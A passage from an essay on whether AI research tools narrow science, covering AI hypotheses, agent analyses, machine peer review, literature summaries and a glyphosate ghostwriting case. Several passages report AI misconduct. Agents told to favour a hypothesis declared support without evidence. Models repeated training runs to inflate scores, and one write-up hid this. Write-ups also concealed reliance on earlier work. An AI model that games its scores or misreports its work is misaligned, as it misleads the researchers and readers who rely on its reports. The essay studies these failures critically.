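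The check of unmatched titles implies that about 8% of GPT-5.1's references in the masked-citation task, and about 44% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's, were to papers that don't exist. Xu and colleagues found that invalid references were far rarer in real papers, so most authors must choose their own references, use tools that search, or remove the errors. An author who does any of these things can also add a critical study that the model left out. A reader who asks a chatbot for the three best papers on a question sees only the model's selection, and three is a much tighter limit than ten.

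## Experiments on the hypotheses and conclusions AI systems produce

Scientists now ask LLMs for candidate explanations, and some let AI agents choose the question, analyse the data and write up the result. If these systems propose a narrower set of ideas than people do, minority hypotheses could go unpublished.

An early test showed that AI-generated research ideas can each look original and still repeat one another. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto compared human and AI research ideas, with more than 100 language-processing researchers taking part. Reviewers scored the AI ideas about 0.6 points higher for novelty, and the difference in feasibility could have been due to chance. But when the model generated ideas in bulk, many were duplicates, which a scientist who asks for only one idea can't notice.

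### Hypotheses for puzzles from real papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They collected 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and used an LLM to extract the puzzle, the background and the authors' own hypotheses from each. After the researchers removed passages that gave the hypotheses away, 26 models proposed as many hypotheses for each puzzle as the authors had. The authors then received five of the machine hypotheses for their own paper and rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, which came to 25,139 sets of ratings.

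Nineteen of the models answer directly, and their hypotheses clustered. The other seven are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their hypotheses ranged more widely, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference between their spread and that of the human authors. However, each puzzle had hypotheses from only one human team, so the study cannot show whether ten groups that consulted these models would think of as many hypotheses as ten groups that did not. The software that measured spread also cannot reliably distinguish two hypotheses that name the same protein but give it different roles.

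The models differed most from people in how rarely they proposed a null hypothesis, meaning here a prediction that an effect does not exist. Authors proposed one in 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often, including one that could search the web. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null, none of the models did. When nearly everyone expects an effect, the dissenting hypothesis is often that none exists. In the dispute over beta amyloid in muscle disease, for example, a model might have suggested twenty ways the protein could damage muscle without suggesting that it was absent.

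Bao and colleagues suspect that the models propose few nulls because of their training data, since journals seldom publish null results. Models that developers had not yet trained as assistants did not consistently propose more nulls, so an assistant's tendency to please its user is probably not the whole cause. The comparison with human authors puts the models at a slight disadvantage, since some authors may have seen preliminary results before they settled on a null.

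Published work has changed in a similar way. In medicine and the social sciences, the share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release. Bao and colleagues did not identify which authors had used an LLM, so the timing is only suggestive. They did rule out the simple explanation that LLMs remove null statements when polishing text, because the proportion of null statements stayed the same when an LLM polished 100,000 older abstracts.

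Scientists' own preferences could narrow the range further. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they considered less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to pursue it was 0.31 points higher, compared with 0.12 for a point of novelty. A varied list of suggestions can therefore still lead to conventional research. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, regardless of how they rated the quality. All the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so this reluctance may reflect distrust of AI.

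Using an LLM to choose among ideas would not obviously help. DeepSeek-R1 rated machine hypotheses 7.3 for novelty on average and the authors' own hypotheses 6.2, and the gap was wider for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scientists' ratings did not support that preference. LLM judges also gave almost everything a fairly good score, while the scientists marked weak ideas down harshly.

### When the agent also picks the question

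Bao and colleagues gave their models a puzzle that a person had chosen. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) instead gave agents five related papers and asked them to propose a new idea, including the research question. Five agent designs running on five LLMs produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Within an area, two AI ideas differed in meaning by 7.5% less, on average, than two human papers did. The gap appeared in all of the 12 fields except mathematics. The AI ideas were also closer to the five starting papers than later human papers citing those five were.

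Both comparisons may exaggerate the narrowing. An idea that draws on five papers tends to fall between them, so a set of such ideas looks more compact than the papers do. Scientists also cite papers in passing, so some of the later human papers were probably about quite different subjects.

Only 10.5% of the ideas posed a research question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% included a new method. This was even though most of the agents could search for other papers, and they were told to produce novel ideas, often in strong terms. An agent that started from five papers on stomach acid would probably have proposed a new way to measure or reduce acid, without changing how the ulcer problem was framed.

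This reduces the apparent conflict with Bao and colleagues, because a reasoning model may offer many answers to a question but rarely replace the question itself. Tang and Yang also compared agents with many separate human teams, which is a harder standard than comparing them with one team per puzzle. Better models may not close the gap with human teams, since GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model in their study, produced the narrowest range of ideas.

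Agents that carry a project through to a paper show a related problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents worked on questions from existing human research. The original researchers noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. The agents also committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, although the designers had set aside 48 hours for exploration before writing, which a second agent could waive. First approaches are the most likely to occur to everyone, so many agents working this way would tend to pursue the same few approaches.

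The research group Epoch AI found much the same in its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that models given research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. But the scores are rising fast. The leading models averaged 65% in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82% in November.

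In a separate Epoch test, two models each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new technique for training LLMs. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the results with a technique from a paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both write-ups barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed they had built on it. A literature full of such papers would make one old idea look like several independent discoveries, so a minority hypothesis would seem to face more rivals than it did.

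### Forty machine analyses of one question

In one project, 73 teams of social scientists used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as help for the unemployed. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) later gave the same question to two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent completed the task 20 times, from research plan to written conclusion, with no memory of its other runs. The table compares the agents with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random.

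| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates produced | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Estimates consistent with no effect | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Median similarity of two analyses | About 0.45 | About 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Teams or runs using only the 13 countries of an earlier study | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Teams or runs including Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |

Similarity is the number of methodological choices that two analyses share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two analyses make ten choices each and share six, their similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. If they share eight, it is 8/12, or 0.67.

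Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' variety and Claude Code exceeded it. This is fair for Claude Code, which ran about three times as many analyses as the human teams. Its analyses were no more alike than theirs, and its plans included checks that no human plan mentioned. The conclusion about Codex depends on the measure, because it produced about as many estimates as the human teams but its analyses were much more alike. Both agents also narrowed the choice of countries, which had been one of the main reasons the human teams disagreed. Either agent would have been unlikely to find support for a hypothesis that held only in Eastern Europe.

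The researchers then tried to bias the agents. In one version of the instructions, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This changed the agents' methods but barely moved their average estimates. On this measure, the agents were harder to bias than the human teams, among which those opposed to immigration had produced somewhat more negative estimates than neutral ones.

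Another version told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative, and so favoured the hypothesis, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet the number of runs in which it declared support for the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. For Codex, that number rose from 3 to 5.

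Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to missing rules for what would count as support. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans set such a rule in advance, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. Under the instruction to find support, only 8 did. Their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Under the instruction to find support, at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule declared support, but so did at least six of the eight runs with one. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A rule seems to have done little to prevent the agent from declaring support when the agent wrote it after reading the biased instruction.

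### What a sponsor could do with this

Suppose a sponsor wants papers that say immigration reduces support for social policy. Of the 72 human teams with a recorded verdict, 8 reached that conclusion, so the sponsor would have to commission about nine teams for each favourable paper. Claude Code would need about ten runs under neutral instructions, and little more than one under the instruction to find support. Codex would need about four. The sponsor could discard the other runs without anyone outside knowing about them.

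This takes less effort than the kinds of influence in the earlier models. Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist had to wait for scientists to produce misleading results, and Holman and Bruner's company had to find scientists whose methods suited it. A sponsor with an AI agent needs only a dataset and an instruction that sounds like ordinary advice. The resulting papers could all report accurate estimates from the same survey. They would add almost no evidence, but a reader who counted conclusions would see many studies in agreement.

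The estimates barely moved, so a reader who pooled them would be much harder to mislead. The damage therefore depends on whether people, and the tools that summarise papers for them, rely on the estimates or on the authors' account of them. Supporters of a minority hypothesis could use the same method, and in this experiment the instruction favoured a view that few of the human teams had supported. But the method most benefits whoever can pay for more runs and get more papers published.

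The evidence comes from one question and two agents. Codex mostly resisted the instruction, but a sponsor can choose the agent that complies. Nobody gave the human teams a similar instruction, so the study does not show that people would have resisted it.

### A proof that most experts did not expect

These studies don't rule out an AI system reaching a conclusion that few experts hold, and in November 2026 one did. It concerned how quickly computers can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The obvious method for two grids with n rows and n columns takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices requires eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven, according to Quanta Magazine (2021).

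The saving grows because a large matrix can be treated as a two-by-two grid of smaller ones. Each time n doubles, Strassen's method does seven times as much work instead of eight, so the exponent falls from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. By 2024 researchers had lowered it to about 2.371. It cannot be lower than 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Before the proof, IFLScience reported that most experts thought the true value was 2.

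An OpenAI system proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Doubling the width of the matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.76, rather than the 4 that an exponent of 2 would give. The result came in two parts, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October OpenAI published a method that reaches 9/4. Several mathematicians soon re-proved it in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out the algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November paper showed that no method can have a lower exponent. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to shrink a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this step would make the network smaller than another theorem allows, so the faster method cannot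 exist. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the value of the exponent.

This counts against the idea that AI systems can only repeat the prevailing view in the literature they learned from. Decades of papers had treated 2 as the likely answer, but their number didn't matter once there was a proof against it. The question was already one of the most famous in its field, though, so the case shows that AI can give an unexpected answer but doesn't show that it can raise a neglected question.

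### Fields without proofs

The result is persuasive because a wrong proof fails the check however many times a machine tries. Without such a check, errors can get through. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in its collection that Lean had not checked, after a sign error was discovered.

Statistical tests have no such protection. Anyone who tests enough links will find some that look significant by chance, as with the NHANES papers. An agent that can make thousands of attempts is therefore useful in mathematics, but in a field that relies on survey data it risks producing false findings unless it reports every attempt.

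Machine learning falls between the two, because researchers can score a new technique but the scores vary by chance. The best of 20 runs of a useless method would beat the method's true average by nearly 1.9 standard deviations. In Owen and Bye's test, both models exploited this by repeating nearly identical training runs. The transcripts show that both recognised the repeats would inflate their scores, but Sol's write-up did not mention the repeats.

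In experimental sciences, researchers can still test an unusual idea fairly, as they did with the hypothesis about Tmem81 that came from AlphaFold. But this takes time and money, so somebody has to think the idea is worth it. Bao and colleagues' survey suggests that scientists would first test hypotheses that already seem likely.

The difficulty is greatest in fields like the one Alizadeh and colleagues studied. When 73 teams can analyse the same data and disagree about the direction of an effect, an agent's surprising conclusion may be a discovery or a product of its instructions. Readers can check by rerunning the analysis with other reasonable choices, but that takes far longer than reading the abstract. Scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey also rated AI hypotheses lowest in the social sciences, though by small margins.

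## Machine-written peer reviews and literature summaries

Most readers of a paper don't check its data. They rely on peer reviewers to keep out weak work, and on summaries to learn what a literature contains. LLMs now write some of these reviews and summaries, so a minority hypothesis may have to get through an LLM's review and then into an LLM's summary before most scientists hear of it.

### How many reviews a machine wrote

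The best evidence on reviews comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran a detector called EditLens on the reviews for the 2026 meeting. It classified 15,899 of about 75,800 as fully AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi's company sells EditLens, but the detector passed one useful check by labelling none of the conference's 2022 reviews as fully AI-written.

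That check can't measure how well the detector distinguishes reviews written by an LLM from reviews only polished by one. *Sem-Detect* (2026) applied a rival detector to the reviews of about 600 papers from the same meeting and got very different results.

| Detector | Fully AI-written | Human, refined by an LLM | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

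Both detectors find AI use in most reviews. Their estimates differ on how often AI also supplied the opinion, and nobody has the true labels needed to check them. The difference matters to authors. If fully AI-written reviews are distributed randomly among papers, a paper with four reviews has about a 20% chance of getting two or more of them at Emi's rate of 21%, but a 1.4% chance at a rate of 5%.

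Emi argues that many reviewers hand over their judgement to AI, because reviews with more AI text give higher scores, and using AI only to polish the writing would not change the score. But reviewers who use LLMs heavily may already be more lenient or less expert. There is less evidence outside computer science. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) found a growing amount of AI-generated content in a sample that included reviews from *Nature Communications*, which covers all the sciences, but says its method probably misses many reviews that people wrote with AI help.

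### What conferences allow

ICLR lets reviewers use an LLM for spelling and grammar, but a reviewer who has one write the whole review may be breaking the code of ethics. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the organisers can reject a reviewer's own submissions if their reviews contain false claims or invented references. In 2025 the conference also tried giving reviewers automated feedback. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27% of reviewers updated their reviews in response.

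AAAI, another large AI conference, went further and itself commissioned AI reviews for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that an AI system produced all of them in less than a day.

The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi cites, expects machine-written reviews to crowd out human judgement within a few review cycles unless conferences penalise their use. Machine-written reviews take less effort to produce than human ones, and judging the quality of one takes as much work as reviewing the paper.

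### The same paper under a different name

Howell and colleagues borrowed a method from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive the same CV under different names. They took ten articles that the journal *PNAS* had published in early 2025 and removed the authors' names. They then paired each article with every combination of 40 invented names and four real universities: Harvard, Stanford and a little-known public university near each. GPT-4o mini assessed each version 50 times, as an editor and as a specialist reviewer. This produced 80,000 assessments for each of five questions, plus a few with no author shown.

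A low-prestige university affiliation reduced the editor's quality score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The share of reviewer assessments that recommended rejection rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely statistically significant increase. These effects are tiny, but *PNAS* had already accepted all ten papers, so few were borderline enough for a small change in score to alter the decision.

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 252 ICLR submissions, half of them rejected, and changed only the details of a single invented author. The table shows how four of the models rated the same rejected papers when they were attributed to a highly ranked university and to a lower-ranked one.

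| Model | Higher rating with highly ranked university | Higher rating with lower-ranked university | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9% | 7.6% | 65.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9% | 9.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.6% | 6.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 0.9% | 95.1% |

Ties are common partly because the models give whole-number ratings. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to a rating of 6 and 40% to a rating of 5. When the paper lists a different university, the split becomes 52% and 48%. The model prints a 6 both times, although its average rating has dropped from 5.6 to 5.52. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared such averages, the preference for highly ranked universities was far more visible. But an editor sees only the printed rating, so the table better reflects the practical effects.

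An author's record mattered too. Each model, in at least a fifth of comparisons, gave a higher rating to an author with 100 publications in leading venues than to one with none, and the reverse was rare. Some reviews gave the reason openly, including one from Gemini that treated an affiliation with the University of Lagos as "a flag for potential resource constraints". Lykoudis, a general practitioner with no laboratory, would have done badly on both record and affiliation. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) compared economics papers under six universities' names with anonymous versions and found a similar preference for elite institutions.

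Human reviewers have the same bias. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, describe an experiment at a computer science conference where two of each paper's four reviewers could see who had written it. For papers from top universities, seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.58, enough to turn an even chance into 61%. In Howell and colleagues' test, a low-prestige university multiplied the odds of a rejection by only about 1.08. But the two studies used papers of different quality and measured different decisions, and no human reviewers assessed Howell and colleagues' ten articles, so it is still unclear whether a machine reviewer increases or reduces the bias that authors already face.

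Editors can in principle blind a machine more reliably than a person by leaving out the names, but GPT-4o mini identified who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers from the text. Howell and colleagues had to alter titles and abstracts to prevent this. Blinding may therefore fail mostly for work that is already well known.

### Good English and machine prose

Newer models than those in the two experiments also respond to things other than the science. *Style over Substance?* (2026) gave AI reviewers rewritten versions of the same papers. GPT-5.5 preferred the version in native-sounding English 6.8 times as often as the one in non-native English. The ratio was 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Authors who write in a second language therefore have one more reason to let an LLM polish their text.

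It is less certain whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), all three AI reviewers gave LLM-written papers higher scores than matched human ones. The researchers then took the 15 pairs in which the LLM-written paper had the largest lead and asked two people to judge each pair. The human paper won 17 of the 30 judgements and the LLM-written paper won 10. If the judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps also selects the cases in which the AI reviewers were most likely to be wrong.

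Emi found the opposite in real reviews, where submissions with more AI text received lower scores. However, those averages combine human and machine reviews, so they are weak evidence of how AI reviewers score papers. An AI reviewer could also appear to favour machine-written papers without responding to their prose. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites research in which LLM reviewers inflated the ratings of weak papers. If machine-written papers are weaker on average, this inflation would raise their scores more than those of human-written papers.

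The general leniency of AI reviewers is well documented. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by Qwen and 16 of 50 by GPT, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. If leniency raises every paper's score equally, the ranking stays the same. But a journal that accepts everything above a fixed score would publish more papers, which would then have to compete for readers' attention.

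### Papers that divide opinion

None of these experiments gave a model two versions of the same study, one with a mainstream conclusion and one with a minority conclusion. The nearest evidence is indirect. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that LLM scores correlated more strongly with papers' later citations, and with measures of their novelty and conventionality, than with human reviewers' scores. It concludes that LLMs are suited to spotting "conventionally impactful work" but are risky judges of disruptive ideas. The correlation with novelty makes that conclusion less certain.

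The evidence that AI reviewers are alike is more worrying for unusual papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined the ICLR reviews, along with new ones that AI agents wrote for 60 of the papers, and found that AI reviewers lack the diversity of perspectives in human review. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of seeing merit in an unfamiliar argument, a paper has a 49% chance of finding at least one supporter among three independent reviewers, but only a 20% chance if all three submit the same model's opinion.

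AI reviewers also avoid extreme scores. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three models on 300 ICLR submissions, and all three used a narrower range of scores than human reviewers did. Two of them gave comparatively low scores to the papers the conference had picked for talks, its top category. A paper that most reviewers dislike may depend on one reviewer giving it a very high score, which these models would seldom do.

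An AI reviewer can agree closely with human reviewers and still put unpopular papers at a disadvantage. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched human scores more closely than human reviewers matched one another (0.882 against 0.835). A reviewer that always gave the average opinion would score well on such a measure, because individual people depart from the average in different directions. But it would never give an unpopular paper the above-average score it needs.

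There is still a good case for AI reviewers. In an optional survey after the AAAI pilot, with 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and organisers, respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. A tired human reviewer may reject an unfamiliar argument because it conflicts with their beliefs, while a machine can at least check every step. But the pilot's AI reviews were weaker at judging which problems mattered most, and a new idea with many small flaws needs reviewers who can make that judgement.

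### Choosing between proposals

A similar judgement decides which research gets funded. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this judgement with AI-generated proposals for AI safety research. Groups of four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, after discussion and with strong confidence. They estimate that another researcher would agree on these pairs 77% of the time.

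The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on about 55 of the 92 pairs (60%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and Baig and colleagues tested many models. Most scored near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the models are hard to rank. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

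TASTE deliberately excludes proposals on which experts had no clear preference, which would include many minority hypotheses. The 53% figure may be more relevant here than the models' scores, because if experts disagree that much, a proposal that one panel rejects has a fair chance with the next. But a single model advising every panel would tend to recommend rejecting it each time.

### How one tool picks its sources

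Literature summaries can still leave out a published paper. Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, writes literature reports in several steps.

1. It runs a keyword search on about 108 million abstracts and a search by meaning on passages from about 12 million open-access papers.
2. From up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, it keeps the 50 most relevant.
3. It extracts quotes from these, sorts them by theme and writes a section on each theme.
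4. It cites the papers it quoted, and can also cite papers mentioned inside the quotes.

The last step can add a well-cited paper to the report even if the search missed it, but it can't add a paper that nobody cites.

In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025) gave Asta ten questions about the study of science and repeated them four days later. The first ten reports contained 262 references, of which 56 (21%) had more than 100 citations and 28 (11%) had none. For a question about the h-index, the references averaged 287 citations but had a median of 21, because a few papers were cited far more than the rest. The study didn't compare the reports with a human review or with everything published on the same topics, so it is hard to say whether Asta's selection was biased or fair.

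Asta's sources also changed between identical requests. When it was asked twice whether open-access papers get more citations, only 13 of the first report's 38 references appeared in the second. This makes a review harder to reproduce, but it could help a neglected paper. The two reports together cited 54 different papers, so a user who asked twice would have found 16 more than the first report listed. By contrast, the models in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment kept passing over the same papers. Asta's sources don't always change this much, though. On another question, 21 of the first report's 22 references appeared again in the second.

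Across all its users, Asta had cited about 2.1 million different publications in roughly 4 million citations. The range is wide mostly because people ask different questions. About 55% of those publications date from 2020 or later, which is less favorable to a hypothesis whose main evidence is old.

The strongest argument for such tools is how much they can read. Asta typically gathered about 250 passages of around 500 words each and produced its report in about three minutes. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than eight hours to read the passages alone. But a report built from the 50 best matches can still miss a rare view because the sample is small. An LLM that checked every paper on a topic against the same criteria would avoid this weakness, and no human team could do as much in a large field. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa note that Asta's separate paper-finding function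 searches more thoroughly than its summary function.

### Conclusions that grow in the summary

A summary can include the right studies and still overstate their findings. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals did, even when told to be accurate. In a direct comparison with summaries written by people, LLM summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. If 20% of the human summaries contained one, about 55% of the LLM summaries would. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the newest in the study date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

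A summary that leaves out qualifications can hide the reason to take a rival explanation seriously. For example, if a summary had reported only that acid-reducing treatment healed most ulcers, readers would not have learned that the ulcers came back when treatment stopped, which was a clue that something other than acid was involved.

### Questions on which scientists disagree

There seems to be no good direct test of whether AI answers about a live scientific dispute name the minority view, how much space they give it, and whether they describe its best evidence. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa came close. They chose some questions because experts disagree about them, but they recorded which papers Asta cited, not which side those papers took.

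A proper test of whether AI summaries omit minority views should start with disputes in which researchers have surveyed the specialists, so the size of the minority is known. It should also vary the length of the summary, since a view that appears in a 2,000-word report may be left out of a three-sentence reply.

Scoring the answers would be harder. Suppose 10% of specialists hold a view, 3% of papers defend it, and it accounts for a third of the best experiments. An answer could give the view space in proportion to any of these shares, and each choice would be fair by some standard. If the majority side then published twice as many papers without running new experiments, only the view's share of papers would fall. Researchers could measure crowding out directly by asking a model the same question before and after adding such papers to its search results.

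## Documented cases of funded influence on the scientific record

Companies were adding papers to the scientific literature to protect their products long before LLMs existed. In the models of selective sharing and industrial selection, sponsors pass on or pay for genuine results. Some companies have also had employees or hired writers draft articles that outside scientists published under their own names, a practice called ghostwriting. Lawsuits have exposed two of these efforts in unusual detail, one involving a single review of a weedkiller and the other a planned series of articles on hormone drugs.

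### A safety review and its unnamed writers

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller developed by Monsanto, which Bayer bought in 2018. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review of glyphosate's safety in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. They concluded that, under expected conditions of use, Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans".

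In 2017 a lawsuit over non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, made Monsanto's internal emails public. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes one in which an employee proposed a new paper with outside scientists. The employee wrote that Monsanto would save money by doing the writing, that the scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", and that the company had handled the 2000 glyphosate safety review the same way. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against the pesticide industry, describes a 2001 email in *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. The email asked whether the Monsanto team behind the review could have Roundup polo shirts as a thank-you.

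The emails are strong evidence that Monsanto employees did much of the drafting, but weaker evidence of what the named authors contributed. Williams's medical college investigated in 2017 and found "no evidence" that he had broken its rule against ghostwritten papers. The review acknowledged Monsanto scientists' support, which Bayer considers sufficient disclosure. In an interview with Undark (2026), the toxicologist Christopher Borgert said he would expect a company to give authors written summaries of its own studies. That expectation is reasonable, but the email describes more than summaries.

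### Twenty-five years of citations

In *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025), science-and-society researcher Alexander Kaurov and historian of science Naomi Oreskes traced the review's later use. They found that the review was among the 0.1% most-cited academic papers on glyphosate. Retraction Watch reports 614 citations, based on one database. A toxicologist quoted in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* gives 1,311, presumably from a broader database.

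Most of the citing papers did not mention who had written the review. Their authors could hardly have known before 2017, so the later citations matter more. Nestle (2025) quotes Kaurov and Oreskes's finding that most citations carried no caveat "even after the ghost-writing was exposed". Health New Zealand, for example, cited the review in 2024 guidelines for public health officers, though only for the claim that glyphosate is not very poisonous in the short term.

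In Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025), Kaurov and Oreskes also describe the editing history of Wikipedia's articles on Roundup. Several editors had tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but higher-level editors removed it. Those who wanted to keep the review as a source pointed out that it had passed peer review and had not been retracted. Developers train language models on Wikipedia, so a model could learn the review's conclusion without learning that the review was ghostwritten. In AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*, Kaurov says nobody knows how long a correction takes to reach the models.

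Nobody had asked the journal to retract the review until Kaurov and Oreskes did in July 2025. Kaurov suspects that everyone assumed someone else would. The editor, Martin van den Berg, finished his investigation in about a month and retracted the review that November. In his notice, he objected to the unnamed Monsanto writers and to possible undisclosed payments. He also objected that the authors had based their conclusions about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other studies existed.

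### Did the review create the consensus?

Regulators in the United States, Canada, Japan and the European Union have concluded that glyphosate does not cause cancer when people use it as directed. But the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015.

The regulators would probably have reached their conclusion without the review. The European Food Safety Authority said it had considered about 700 references on toxicity, of which this review and another disputed one were two. Regulators also examine companies' original studies, most of which never appear in journals. Of two experts quoted by the Science Media Centre, Melanie Kah thought the review's effect on current decisions was likely minimal, but Ian Shaw thought it had influenced a 2016 report for New Zealand's regulator. That report cited the review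 and reached a similar conclusion, though a citation is weak evidence that a paper changed anyone's mind.

Borgert and 65 others have called for the journal to reinstate the review. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues point out that the retraction notice identified no scientific error. They argue that Monsanto could not share studies belonging to its competitors, and that later reviews that included those studies reached the same conclusion.

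However, some of those later reviews are not independent of the first. One, from 2015, had a Monsanto employee as a named author, and its lead author, Helmut Greim, also signed the call for reinstatement. Another, from 2016, has Williams as its first author. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), the publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating the 2015 review and one from 2013. Authors on both papers defend their work, and one says the 2013 paper was not ghostwritten. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026) summarises a report that the US Environmental Protection Agency had believed for nearly a decade that the 2013 paper was ghostwritten and still relied on it.

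Counting these papers as separate confirmations risks repeating the mistake of the lab that counted one unlucky result five times. The regulators are less likely to make this mistake when they go back to the original animal studies, although companies supplied many of those too.

Both sides have interests to declare. Ten of the 66 signatories reported work or legal involvement connected with glyphosate. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's research, and Borgert and colleagues link the fund to campaigns against industry.

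Whether glyphosate causes cancer is still an open question. In November 2026, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses that, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), connect glyphosate with cancer. Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, replied that the analyses contain no new data and little support for a link. On December 5, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided. The case therefore shows that a company got a favourable review into a field's canon, but not that a true hypothesis was crowded out as a result.

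### Fifty papers for one family of drugs

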